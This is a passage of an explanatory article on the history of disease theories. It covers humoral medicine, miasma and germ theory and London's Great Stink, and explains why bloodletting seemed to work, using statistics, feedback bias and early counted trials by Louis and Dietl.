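# Miasma and humoral medicine: false theories of disease whose remedies sometimes worked

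## What the humoral, miasma and germ theories said

From Greek antiquity into the nineteenth century, physicians who practised humoral medicine attributed illness to an imbalance among four bodily fluids, the humours. Believers in the miasma theory attributed disease, especially epidemics, to air corrupted by decaying matter, and many held this view until late in the nineteenth century. Germ theory, which holds that specific living microbes cause specific infectious diseases, replaced both. Historians and philosophers of science still study the older theories, partly because some of the measures their followers recommended helped.

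In the hot summer of 1858, the sewage of nearly two million Londoners fermented in the River Thames. According to a nineteenth-century medical article, *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*, only deodorizers made the committee rooms of Parliament habitable. *Death and miasma in Victorian London* (Halliday, 2001) describes how this "Great Stink" made legislators attend to the city's sewage and let the engineer Joseph Bazalgette go ahead with his plan for main drains. Most medical opinion held that people caught disease by breathing spoiled air, and official circles had not accepted the physician John Snow's hypothesis that cholera came from polluted water. Londoners were acting on a false account of cholera, but the drains helped because they took sewage away from the water that people drank. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck an area that Bazalgette's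 system did not yet protect, and by the 1890s, the Historical Association notes, the disease had disappeared from Britain.

### Humoral medicine

*The Nature of Man*, one of the Greek medical treatises traditionally attributed to Hippocrates (c. 460–c. 370 BC), describes four humours in the body: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. In its account, a person is healthy when the four are well mixed and in due proportion, and feels pain when there is too much or too little of one, or when one separates from the rest. Hippocratic writers disagreed on the list. The treatise *Affections* attributes every disease to bile and phlegm alone. Galen (129–c. 216), a Greek physician who worked in Rome, did most to make the four-humour version standard. He argued for it from philosophy, anatomy and his own patients, according to the Qatar Digital Library. Physicians in the Islamic world built on his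 work, and Unani practitioners in the Indian subcontinent still do.

Each humour had two of four basic qualities. The Royal College of Physicians' *Science or Superstition* sets out the links that Galen's followers drew from there to the elements, the seasons and the organs:

| Humour | Qualities | Element | Season | Main source in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | hot and wet | air | spring | liver |
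| Yellow bile | hot and dry | fire | summer | liver |
| Black bile | cold and dry | earth | autumn | spleen |
| Phlegm | cold and wet | water | winter | brain |

These pairings let a physician reason from the weather to the patient. Physicians considered both winter and phlegm cold and wet, so they believed phlegm built up in winter and settled on the chest. *The Legacy of Humoral Medicine* (Lagay, 2002) gives a similar example for spring, when warmth and damp were supposed to increase the blood and cause nosebleeds and dysentery. Physicians also believed the body made its humours from food, so diet mattered, as did age, exercise and habits. Later teachers in Galen's tradition grouped the outside influences under six headings, the "non-naturals": air, food and drink, sleep and waking, exercise and rest, evacuation and retention, and the passions of the mind. The name distinguishes them from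 the "naturals", such as the humours and organs, which make up the body.

Treatment followed the rule of cure by opposites. The physician began with a long history, because people differed in their natural balance and he might otherwise mistake a patient's normal disposition for a disease. He then countered the excess, using cooling things against heat and moistening things against dryness. Galen left detailed instructions for a barley soup. He believed it cooled and moistened the body, and he recommended it for "burning fevers". Thin soup also gives a feverish patient water and a little nourishment, which help whether or not yellow bile caused the fever.

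Physicians could also remove the surplus. Purgatives emptied the bowels, emetics emptied the stomach, and bloodletting drew off blood and the small amounts of the other humours it was thought to carry. That belief may help explain why physicians bled patients for so many different complaints. Bloodletting was common enough to be joked about. In a story told by Bar Hebraeus, a Syriac writer who died in 1286, a thief steals a man's clothes at a public bath. The man runs out naked after him, until a physician stops him and insists on bleeding him for overexcitement.

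Humoral theory was based partly on observation. Lagay points out that Hippocratic physicians watched which fluids, such as sweat, urine, vomit or blood, left the body around the time a patient got better. A physician who thought these discharges caused the recovery would want to induce them.

The treatments outlasted the theory. In the 1640s the Flemish scholar J. B. van Helmont reported that the spleen held no black bile, and he condemned bleeding and purging as ineffective. According to the Royal College of Physicians, medicine had fully discredited the humours as real substances by the 1800s, but bleeding and mild purging remained standard well into that century. A physician who bled a patient in 1830 was therefore testing a remedy with humoral origins, but his results were only weak evidence about the humours themselves.

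### Miasma and the quarrel with contagionism

A theory of individual balance has difficulty explaining epidemics, in which people of every age, diet and temperament fall ill together. *The Nature of Man* therefore attributes epidemics to something everyone shares, the air they breathe. *On Airs, Waters, and Places*, another Hippocratic treatise, advises a physician arriving in an unfamiliar city to study its seasons and winds, its exposure to the rising sun, whether its water is marshy or hard, whether the ground is bare or wooded, and how much the inhabitants eat, drink and exert themselves. That list does not single out rotting matter, but later writers took from the treatise the habit of looking for the cause of an epidemic in the locality.

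The miasma theory came out of this tradition. *Structural realism beyond physics* (Tulodziecki, 2016) describes it as a cluster of related views. Its adherents agreed that decomposing organic matter, such as sewage, corpses or marsh plants, released noxious vapours called miasmas into the air nearby. They held that people who breathed in these vapours fell ill, and that the type and severity of the disease depended on the weather, crowding, ventilation and each person's constitution. The theory became more exact over time. In the seventeenth century, the English physician Thomas Sydenham spoke loosely of an "epidemic constitution" of the atmosphere. His successors in the mid-nineteenth century argued over which materials gave off the most miasma and how heat affected putrefaction.

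William Farr, who ran the statistical work of the General Register Office in London, produced the most sophisticated version of miasma theory, the zymotic theory. Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, dates its dominance in Britain from the 1840s to the 1870s. Farr coined the word "zymotic" from the Greek for fermentation and drew heavily on the German chemist Justus von Liebig. In their account, decomposing organic matter enters the blood through the breath or by contact. It makes similar matter in the blood decompose, and that matter spreads the decomposition further, much as a little ferment works through a whole vat. The process ends when the blood has no susceptible matter left, which explained why people catch certain diseases only once.

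Farr held that each disease had its own zymotic material. This material became airborne by interacting with miasma and could then travel, whereas miasma stayed local. An epidemic could therefore cross the country but spare one district and ravage another nearby. In this theory the whole process was chemical, and Liebig explicitly rejected the idea that the zymotic material was alive.

The miasma theory was strong by the standards of 1850. It explained the seasonal pattern of disease, the high death rates in prisons, workhouses and crowded districts, epidemics that appeared where nobody could trace a route of infection, and the failure of quarantines against cholera. Supporters of contagionism, the view that a disease passes from person to person, directly or on objects, struggled to explain the last two. Contagionists favoured quarantine. Their opponents thought it useless or harmful and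 called for sanitary reform, which meant drains, sewers, clean streets, ventilation and piped water.

Many doctors mixed the two positions. Some held that cholera or typhus did not spread between people in clean air but could become contagious in foul air and crowded rooms, a view known as contingent contagionism. In 1824 the *Medico-Chirurgical Review* said that it had always held this view of yellow fever. Farr's theory was also a mixture, since his zymotic materials were specific to each disease and multiplied in the patient's blood. "The miasma theory" therefore covers several related theories, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

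Miasma theorists also disagreed about smell. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the campaign for sanitary reform, argued that "all smell is disease", and *The Thames Embankment* (Porter, 1998) finds that Londoners tended to worry more about their air than about the quality of their water. But *Re-odorization, Disease, and Emotion in Mid-Nineteenth-Century England* (Tullett, 2018) shows that surgeons and physicians of the period argued that odour did not indicate disease-causing matter, and that they distrusted the sense of smell as subjective. An 1860 medical article, *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?*, mocked the habit of tracing typhus in a farmhouse to the dung heap and an outbreak in a village to the duck pond. Tullett concludes that ventilation and disinfection went ahead despite medical attitudes to smell, and that reformers used stench mainly to work on their readers' emotions.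 If he is right, disgust was an important reason for building the sewers, along with medical theory.

### Germ theory

Germ theory differs from the zymotic theory in holding that the agent of disease is alive. A microbe multiplies, and it descends only from microbes of its own kind, so filth that contains no cholera bacteria cannot give anyone cholera, however strongly it smells. Germ theory also differs from contagionism, because some microbes do not normally pass directly from person to person. The Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro anticipated germ theory in 1546, when he wrote of imperceptible "seeds" of contagion. Louis Pasteur, Joseph Lister and Robert Koch developed the modern theory from the 1860s onwards, and Lagay judges that it was indisputably established in Western medicine by 1900.

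Cholera is now understood to come from the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*, which people swallow in water or food contaminated with an infected person's faeces. In the gut it releases a toxin that causes profuse watery diarrhoea, and the loss of fluid can kill within hours. Typhoid fever, caused by *Salmonella* Typhi, spreads by the same route, and some people go on shedding the bacterium long after they feel well. With both diseases, people mistake the smell of sewage for the real cause, which it accompanies. A town that carries its sewage well away from its drinking water removes both the smell and the danger. If it masks the smell with chemicals, or flushes the sewage into a river from which others drink, the danger remains. English policy favoured flushing for a period in the 1840s and 1850s, on miasmatic grounds, as *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes.

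Malaria, whose name comes from the Italian for "bad air", is an infection with *Plasmodium* parasites, which *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from one person's blood to another's. The mosquitoes breed in standing water and bite mostly between dusk and dawn. People who drained a marsh or shut their windows against the "night air" could protect themselves from malaria without suspecting that mosquitoes carried it.

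Tuberculosis does travel through the air. A person with the disease in the lungs coughs out tiny droplets containing *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, and other people inhale them, most easily in crowded and badly ventilated rooms. People who opened the windows for fear of rotting matter were right that the air carried the disease but wrong about where it came from. Some believers in miasma came closer, since Halliday's list of corrupting matter also includes the exhalations of infected people.

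### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| c. 460–c. 370 BC | Life of Hippocrates, the supposed author of the treatises on the humours and on airs, waters and places |
| 129–c. 216 | Life of Galen, who makes the four humours the basis of a medical system |
| 1543 | Andreas Vesalius publishes an anatomy based on human dissection, which undermines Galen's |
| 1546 | Fracastoro publishes his book on contagion |
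| 1628 | William Harvey shows that the heart pumps blood around the body |
| 1640s | Van Helmont denies that the spleen holds black bile and condemns bloodletting |
| 1831 | Cholera reaches Britain |
| 1842 | Chadwick reports on the sanitary condition of the labouring population; Farr sets out the zymotic theory |
| 1849 | Snow first publishes his view that cholera spreads through water |
| 1858 | The Great Stink; Snow dies |
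| 1866 | London's last cholera epidemic |
| 1867 | Lister describes his use of carbolic acid against germs in wounds |
| 1882–1883 | Koch identifies the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and cholera |
| 1890s | Cholera has gone from Britain; in 1897 Ronald Ross finds malaria parasites in mosquitoes |

### Three questions about a theory that "worked"

People who say that the miasma theory worked may mean that an action based on it achieved its intended result. This is practical success, and strictly it belongs to the action rather than the theory. Bazalgette's drains had a good deal of it, but flushing sewage into rivers, which was based on the same theory, did not.

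They may instead mean that observations matched what the theory implied, which is predictive success. The miasma theory's record on this was mixed. Farr expected miasma to thin out with height, and he found that cholera deaths in London fell as the ground rose above the Thames. *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health* reports that people of all classes predicted pestilence, cholera and fever during the Great Stink. One Thames waterman did fall ill with malignant cholera, which caused general alarm, but no epidemic followed. Philosophers of science give particular weight to use-novel predictions, which are correct predictions of facts that nobody used in building the theory, because a theorist can usually find a way to fit facts already known. Tulodziecki argues that the miasma theory made several use-novel predictions.

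Whether the theory was true is a separate matter. The claim was that decaying matter in the air causes cholera, and it does not.

A theory of disease can be true without providing a cure, and a false one can still lead to useful measures. Koch identified the cause of tuberculosis in 1882, but doctors had no drug that could cure it until streptomycin arrived in the 1940s. Londoners in 1858 had a false theory and made a forecast that failed, but the theory still led them to build good drains.

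## Bedside experience: why bleeding and purging seemed to work

Unlike London's drains, which carried away something that made people ill, bleeding usually removed nothing harmful. Yet doctors kept doing it for more than two thousand years, and many of them watched their patients closely. In *Blood-Letting in Pneumonia* (1896), A. N. Perkins recalled his first pneumonia patient, a farmer in his early twenties with a high fever, chest pain and bloody phlegm, who had to sit propped up in bed to breathe. Perkins bled him until he felt faint, then gave him tartar emetic to make him sweat. In the evening he gave him calomel, a mercury purgative, and Dover's powder, which contains opium. The next day the farmer was much better. Perkins doubted that newer treatments without bleeding would have relieved him as quickly.

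Perkins may have reported all this accurately. But the opium alone would have eased the pain and the cough, and the farmer might have improved that day without any treatment. Perkins had no equally ill, untreated patient to compare him with.

### Patients who would have recovered anyway

Most people who fall ill get better, whatever treatment they receive. Steen (1986), in *From Our Foreign Correspondent*, quotes Carol MacCormack of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, who said that 90 to 95 per cent of infections heal by themselves and that "almost anything might appear to help". Even pneumonia, a frightening disease before antibiotics, often ended in recovery. *Pneumonia*, an old medical paper, argues that patients with the usual adult form, confined to the lower lobe of one lung, recover so regularly that they do not need bleeding to survive.

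The Edinburgh physician James Gregory, famous in the early nineteenth century for bleeding his patients, taught that six, eight or ten bleedings over two or three weeks would commonly stop an ordinary pneumonia. *Blood-Letting*, an 1887 article in *The Hospital*, quotes his advice with some admiration. But in patients who survive untreated lobar pneumonia, the fever usually breaks after about a week, so a doctor who kept bleeding such patients for two or three weeks could nearly always say that the disease stopped during the treatment.

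A doctor could see most of his patients recover even if his treatment was killing some of them. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients with a certain fever recover if left alone, and that bleeding saves nobody and kills five who would have lived. A doctor who bleeds all 100 sees 25 die and 75 recover and thank him. Bleeding has raised the number of deaths from 20 to 25, but he cannot tell the five it killed from the 20 who would have died anyway.

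Even a colleague who never bled would not settle the matter quickly. If each man treated 100 similar patients, the bleeder would do as well as his colleague or better more than one time in five, purely by luck. To detect the harm reliably they would need far more patients. The usual formula for the number in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The 0.05 is the difference in recovery rates that the two men are looking for, and the expression in the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. They would therefore need about 1,100 patients each. A doctor who saw thirty such cases a year would take more than 36 years to reach that number, and he would have to keep proper records and find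 a colleague willing to leave patients alone.

Timing could also make a treatment seem to work. People with a long illness have good and bad weeks, and they send for the doctor in a bad one. Someone whose pain averages five on a ten-point scale, and who calls for help when it reaches eight, will probably be nearer five at the next visit. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, warns that it still leads evaluators to credit health programmes with improvements that would have happened anyway, because the programmes enrol people whose measurements are unusually bad.

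*An Essay Read before the Medical Association of the State of Georgia*, from 1860, describes a trial of bleeding in intermittent fever, which was usually malaria. Its author chose patients whose fevers had kept returning despite quinine and bled them during the cold stage, when they were shivering. He reported that in every case the cold stage was shorter and the hot stage milder. But these patients might have improved without bleeding, because he had chosen people who were having a particularly bad run, and an attack of malarial fever passes within hours anyway. He then gave them moderate doses of quinine, which "established the cure". Quinine kills malaria parasites in the blood and was the only drug in the trial that acted on the disease, but it got little of the credit.

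Patients make the same inference as doctors. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, a recent survey study, gave people scenarios about a range of conditions. They wanted to continue a treatment much more often if some improvement had followed it, even though the improvement might have had another cause.

### What the doctor could see within the hour

Natural recovery can make any treatment look good, including a sugar pill. Bleeding also had visible effects. A person who loses a pint or more of blood quickly may turn pale, sweat and feel faint, and a restless patient may lie still. Perkins wrote that the lancet, the small knife used to open a vein, controlled a racing heart and brought down a dangerous temperature. Defenders of bleeding in a debate at the Philadelphia County Medical Society also cited the immediate relief it gave.

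These doctors were probably right about much of what they saw, but they mistakenly treated the pulse and the fever as measures of the disease. A weaker pulse after bleeding may mean only that the patient has less blood. Doctors have made similar mistakes much more recently. *Comparison of veterinary drugs and veterinary homeopathy* lists bloodletting beside the anti-arrhythmic drugs that doctors once gave to patients with heart disease. Doctors could see on a heart trace that these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took them were more likely to die.

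Purging was even more convincing to a physician who believed that discharges brought about recovery. A strong purgative produces a discharge every time, so within a few hours he saw what he took to be the cure working, whether or not the patient was getting better.

Several historians have argued that doctors bled patients mainly to reassure them and look competent. Drakman (2024) doubts this in *The Open Body Closed*, for which she read 8,807 annual reports that Swedish provincial doctors wrote between 1820 and 1900. She points out that these doctors also had opium and alcohol, which calmed people at least as visibly. A doctor who cared chiefly about prestige would have done better to promote opium, since almost anyone could open a vein. Doctors also always want to look competent, so this motive cannot explain why they gave up bleeding. These are good objections to the claim about motives,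 but a doctor who sincerely wanted to cure people could still mistake a quick, visible effect for a cure.

### The patients nobody heard from

A treatment's reputation depends on who talks about it. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) tested whether people with good results talk more, by comparing Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials in which participants had received the same book. The comparison used the 587 of 1,359 reviews that gave both a change in weight and the time it had taken. At about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93 per cent) reported losing at least 10 kilograms, against 19 of 71 participants (27 per cent) in the trial that shared its individual data. The average loss was about 25 kilograms in the reviews and about 7 in the trials.

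The researchers divided the reviews into ten successive periods from 1996 to 2012 and found a gap of similar size in each. That makes paid reviewers a less likely explanation, because fake reviews ought to cluster around a new edition or a sales campaign.

They found the same pattern, though a weaker one, in 552 reviews of herbal and vitamin pills for fertility. Among reviewers who had taken the pills for about one menstrual cycle, 53 per cent reported a pregnancy. In a German study, 38 per cent of women trying to conceive did so in the first cycle. The German women should have had the better chance, because the study excluded couples with fertility problems and taught the rest to time intercourse. By contrast, the reviewers who said how long they had been trying had typically done so for a year before buying the pills. By the third cycle, the gap between the two groups could have been due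 to chance.

de Barra and colleagues then asked about 100 people in each of three experiments to choose between two diets after reading reviews. People strongly preferred the diet with typical Amazon reviews to one whose reviews the researchers had picked and edited to match the trial results. The warmth of the reviews seems to have mattered more than the kilograms. When the two sets were equally positive and differed only in the weight loss they reported, the preference disappeared.

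If this bias flattered all treatments equally, the best one would still have the best name. The researchers show mathematically that it need not. Let d(x) be the share of patients with outcome x, and f(x) the chance that someone with that outcome reports it, which rises as outcomes improve. The average outcome that other people hear about is then

∫ x d(x) f(x) dx ÷ ∫ d(x) f(x) dx,

so each result counts in proportion to how likely people are to mention it. For any treatment, there is some possible treatment that is strictly worse but sounds better under a bias of this kind.

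A harsh treatment can seem better than a gentle one if it kills patients who would otherwise have survived as invalids. Suppose 100 patients take a gentle treatment: 60 recover fully, 30 survive as invalids and 10 die. Another 100 take a harsh treatment, and 60 recover fully but the other 40 die. Among the survivors, two-thirds of the first group are well, compared with everyone in the second. De Barra and colleagues suggest that bloodletting may have benefited from this effect. It was most dangerous to people who were already frail, so those who survived it could look healthier than people who had not been bled.

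It is hard to say how far this applied to bleeding, because nobody has comparable records for patients in 1800. The bias would have affected neighbours, and hospital physicians who lost sight of patients after discharge, more than a family doctor, who knew which of his patients had died. But family doctors were also under pressure to bleed. Perkins wrote that when he was young, a doctor who lost a pneumonia patient without bleeding him would have "aroused the neighborhood" and endangered his career. If the patient died after bleeding, people could blame the pneumonia. A doctor therefore risked his income as well as his patient if he withheld bleeding to find out what would happen.

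### How the theory absorbed its failures

Doctors saw some patients die soon after being bled, and had to make sense of it. Humoral medicine offered many explanations because it fitted each treatment to the patient's own balance of humors, the season and the stage of the disease. Doctors could therefore always attribute a failure to a mistake in applying the theory.

Nineteenth-century doctors kept this habit after they had stopped talking about humours. Gregory said that a single bleeding could cure pneumonia, but that families very rarely called the doctor early enough. *General Treatment of Fevers and Acute Internal Inflammations* quotes a Baltimore professor, William T. Howard, who called bleeding the great remedy for pneumonia if the doctor used "proper discrimination and judgment". Howard said that excessive bleeding had driven some people who saw it to give up the remedy altogether.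 Perkins thought that most pneumonia patients did not need bleeding, but that it might save certain severely ill patients who would surely die otherwise.

Taken together, these explanations cover every possible result:

| | Patient recovers | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor bleeds** | Bleeding cured him | The doctor bled too late, too little or too much |
| **Doctor does not bleed** | It was a mild case that did not need bleeding | Bleeding would have given him a chance |

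Any one of these explanations may be true of a particular patient. Antibiotics also work better when given early, and modern doctors adjust doses to the person. But the bleeders chose their explanation after they knew the result. If Perkins had written down beforehand which patients would die without bleeding, and someone had then left half of them unbled, the results could have proved him wrong. Without such a test, any unbled patient who recovered was by definition not one of the severe cases he had in mind.

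Defenders of bloodletting also tried to limit who could judge it. One of the Philadelphia speakers complained of a critic who had never used a lancet, and the 1887 article insists that only people with long personal experience of bloodletting may judge it. That rule would leave the judgment to the people most exposed to these errors. The article nevertheless concedes that doctors who avoided bleeding got better results on the whole.

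### How useless cures spread

So far the question has been why someone who already bled patients would continue. Remedies also have to reach new users, and here a useless one can have an odd advantage. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, built a mathematical model in which sick people copy remedies they see other sick people using. In its simplest version, a user displays the remedy until he recovers, gives it up or dies. The number of people he converts is, on average,

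conversions per year ÷ (recovery rate + abandonment rate + death rate).

People are less likely to abandon a remedy that works, which helps it spread. But they also recover sooner, so others have less time to see them using it. With figures close to those in the paper, untreated patients are ill for two months on average, a recovery rate of six a year, and each sick user converts others at a rate of twelve a year. If users abandon a useless remedy at a rate of two a year, and we ignore the few deaths, each user converts 12 ÷ (6 + 2) = 1.5 others, and the remedy spreads. If another remedy doubles the speed of recovery and hardly anyone abandons it, each user converts about 12 ÷ 12 = 1 other, so it barely replaces the users it loses.

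In the model, useless and even harmful remedies spread best when people use or recommend them only while ill, rarely give them up, and do not get the illness again. If people keep recommending a remedy after they recover, or fall ill repeatedly and use it each time, effective remedies usually spread best. The model assumes that people copy a remedy without judging how well it worked for someone else. Tanaka and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an onlooker can rarely tell whether the other person had the same disease or would have recovered anyway. They accept that if people could reliably tell which remedies worked, only effective ones would spread.

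Their model fits self-treatment better than it fits a trained physician, who learned to bleed from teachers and books. It may apply better to the Swedish peasants in Drakman's reports, who kept bleeding themselves after their doctors had turned against the practice. One doctor complained that they did so "for every little thing". But under Gregory's schedule, too, the patients who benefited least demonstrated the treatment for longest. A patient who recovered in three days had one or two bleedings, while one who stayed ill for three weeks might have ten, with family and neighbours coming and going.

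None of this explains why people thought of bleeding in the first place. Galen's authority does not explain it either, because many unrelated cultures have bled the sick, and most of them owed nothing to Greek medicine. They bled for different complaints and by different methods, so it is unlikely that they had all discovered the same real benefit. Perhaps people find it easy to believe, under almost any theory of disease, that letting something out of the body will remove what is wrong with it.

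### Why centuries of practice did not improve bleeding

People often improve a technique, such as making boats or bows, without understanding it. They copy what worked, vary it a little and keep the better versions. Doctors bled patients for two thousand years, although one might expect the same process to have led them to abandon the practice.

In an experiment on this kind of improvement, published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student in a chain of five. Across fourteen chains, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour to about 146, close to the maximum of 154. But when students had to say which of two wheels would roll faster, the fifth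 in the chain scored no better than the first.

In another fourteen chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels were no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights sit to the axle and where the centre of mass lies at the start. Most of the theories that had any truth in them covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited such a theory mainly tried wheels that suited it, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory. Humoral medicine may have narrowed physicians' experiments in much the same way. They argued much more about which vein to open, how much blood to take and on which day than about whether to bleed at all.

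Other researchers dispute what the wheel shows about understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a research team in Lyon, points out that the Lille test allowed the answer "no difference", which was always wrong, so students who expected every answer to be right equally often would have lost marks. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option and found that understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. Speeds rose again, and the written theories improved over the first four places in the chain. Scores on the comparison test were unrelated to speed, and the Gothenburg researchers concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when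 they had practised building them.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports a further objection from the researcher Olivier Morin: the Lille students avoided plainly bad settings, so they were not tinkering at random. Robert Boyd, one of the experimenters, still thought the evidence favoured improvement by accumulation over individual insight. The replies make it doubtful that the students learned nothing, but all three groups found that the wheels got faster, which is the result that matters for bleeding.

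The wheel improved because each student got a clear score within a minute or so, on the same wheel and the same track. A physician waited days or weeks for a result, each patient was different from the last, and most recovered whatever he did. Under those conditions people cannot tell which changes are improvements, so improvements do not accumulate. A technique's long use is good evidence for it only if its users could have noticed when it failed.

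Modern doctors have some of the same difficulty. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* notes that doctors' own observations may lead them to credit a treatment for healing that happened naturally, and that a widely used treatment can take years or even decades to disappear after trials strongly suggest it has no net benefit.

### What did help, and whether the theory earned the credit

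A sick person could still gain a good deal from a humoral physician. De Barra and colleagues point out that healers who had seen many similar cases could tell a frightened family what the illness was and how it would probably progress. By declaring someone ill, they also helped that person get rest and support from others. Humoral physicians ordered light food, drink, quiet and regular hours, and somebody had to sit with the patient to provide them.

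Galen's barley soup also helped, and his theory led him to it, so the theory had some practical success. But a thirsty patient asks for a drink without any theory, and the same system included purging, which removes water from the body. A physician who followed it faithfully would give both the soup and the purgative, and could not have discovered from the theory that only the soup helped.

Bleeding did not depend on humoral theory. Drakman searched the Swedish reports for the language of humoral medicine and found almost none. The word for "equilibrium" never appears, and "balance" appears twice, both times about bookkeeping. Black bile and yellow bile are mentioned four times each. In contrast, *jemn*, meaning "even", appears 626 times, often to describe a healthy flow. These doctors thought of the body as a system of moving fluids and bled patients to clear blockages. The 1887 article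 in *The Hospital* defends bleeding in a similar way, arguing that any engineer would tap an overfull set of pipes to relieve it. Physicians had bled patients both to correct a surplus of humours and to restart a stalled flow, and they saw patients recover in both cases, so the recoveries were hardly evidence for either theory.

Doctors seem to have stopped bleeding patients because their ideas about the body changed, rather than because of how many patients recovered or died. Drakman found no discussion of the value of bleeding in the indexes of Sweden's two main medical journals. In 1860 a doctor named Malmberg reported with pleasure that he had been sternly rebuking people who practised "this despicable art", though he had prescribed it himself two years earlier. Drakman thinks doctors had come to see the body as closed and self-contained, and so saw an open vein as a loss of strength.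 Hook (2013), in *Why so long to abandon bloodletting*, likewise gives more weight to new ideas about physiology and inflammation than to the figures that the French physician Pierre Louis had collected.

Doctors still bleed patients for a few disorders. In haemochromatosis, an inherited condition, the body absorbs too much iron from food, and the surplus slowly damages the liver, heart and other organs. Red blood cells contain a lot of iron, so doctors draw off about a pint of blood at a time, and the body uses its stored iron to make new cells. In polycythaemia vera, the bone marrow makes too many red cells, which thicken the blood and can cause clots. Removing blood thins it. Surgeons also sometimes use leeches to drain blood from a reattached finger or a skin graft until new veins grow.

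A humoral physician would have found these treatments familiar, and in polycythaemia his diagnosis of too much blood would have been nearly right. If he bled every flushed and heavy patient, he must occasionally have helped someone with the disease, though he could not have known which one. Doctors today identify such patients by measuring the iron or red cells in their blood, and measure again to decide when to stop treatment.

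## Counted patients: trials of bleeding and of lemons

Doctors who relied on memory could not tell whether bleeding helped their patients. In the 1820s the Paris physician Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis tried to find out by counting. He disliked words such as "frequently", because a reader could not tell whether a frequent symptom affected twenty patients in a hundred or eighty. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, an 1836 review of his work, describes his numerical method. He recorded every patient in the same detail, sorted the records into groups of similar cases and compared the totals.

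Louis doubted the theory of François Broussais, a fellow Parisian who taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs. Broussais and his followers covered the skin over the affected organ with leeches. France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833, according to the James Lind Library, an online history of treatment testing.

### Early bleeding against late bleeding

Louis published his figures on bleeding in 1828 and enlarged them into a book in 1835. His main series consisted of 78 pneumonia patients, all healthy until the disease began. All were bled, and 28 died. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a digest from the period, reports that most patients were bled two or three times and one seven times, usually losing 10 to 15 ounces each time. Retellings often miss that every patient was bled, and a short life of Louis in Hektoen International, a medical history journal, describes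 him as comparing a treated group with an untreated one.

He actually compared patients by the day of their first bleeding. The comparison covers 77 of the 78:

| First bleeding | Patients | Deaths | Average length of illness in survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 4 | 41 | 18 (44%) | about 17½ days |
| Days 5 to 9 | 36 | 9 (25%) | about 20 days |

This was a reasonable test of many doctors' belief that a large, prompt bleeding could stop an inflammation at once. If they were right, the patients bled early should have done much better. The survivors among them recovered about three days sooner, but a larger share of the group died. Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

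Louis looked for other explanations. The group bled early contained nearly twice as many people over fifty, and pneumonia is far more dangerous to the old. He also compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference. Chance could also explain the gap in deaths of 19 percentage points, because with so few patients the 95 per cent range runs from about 2 points in favour of early bleeding to 40 points against it. Morabia (1996), in *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology*, reanalysed the data and broadly confirmed Louis's reading that early bleeding seemed to shorten the illness of those who survived, and may have killed more patients overall. Morabia also found mistakes in some of Louis's averages, which had made bleeding look slightly better than it should.

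The study's design may have produced part of both results, even if bleeding did nothing. A patient first bled on day seven had to be still alive and still ill that day, so the late group could not include the most rapid deaths or the quickest recoveries. Leaving out rapid deaths makes late bleeding look safer, and leaving out quick recoveries makes recovery after it look slower.

The same problem affects figures that James Jackson added from the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases*, an 1837 review, gives his results for 34 patients. Jackson noticed that early recovery was more closely associated with early admission to hospital than with anything else, and the reviewer credited the hospital's diet and discipline. But a patient who enters hospital on the fourteenth day of illness cannot have recovered on the tenth.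 Five of Jackson's patients were not bled, except that one of them had six leeches applied. These five took 14.6 days to recover on average, compared with 13.0 for the other 29. Five patients are too few to show much, and their disease had been milder to begin with.

Louis's bedside notes are in some ways more convincing than his averages. He described a young man who entered hospital within a day of falling ill, breathless and in pain, and was bled of 25 ounces, enough to make him faint. The next day his pulse was slower and his anxiety had gone. Bleeding had made him more comfortable, and many onlookers took this to mean that the pneumonia had been cut short. But Louis listened to his chest and found that the diseased area had grown. It kept growing until the fifth day, and the man did not begin to recover until the ninth or tenth.

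Even so, he wrote that doctors should not neglect bleeding in severe inflammations of important organs, although it had "narrow limits". He preferred the lancet to leeches. Hook points out that later writers on both sides of the argument cited him.

### Patients whom nobody bled

Józef Dietl, a physician in Vienna, published the missing comparison in 1849. *Treatment of Pneumonitis, Etc*, an American editorial of 1852, gives his figures. "Diet alone" here means what doctors called expectant treatment, in which they nursed the patient and waited:

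| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 85 | 17 | 20% |
| Tartar emetic, without bleeding | 106 | 22 | 21% |
| Diet alone | 189 | 14 | 7% |

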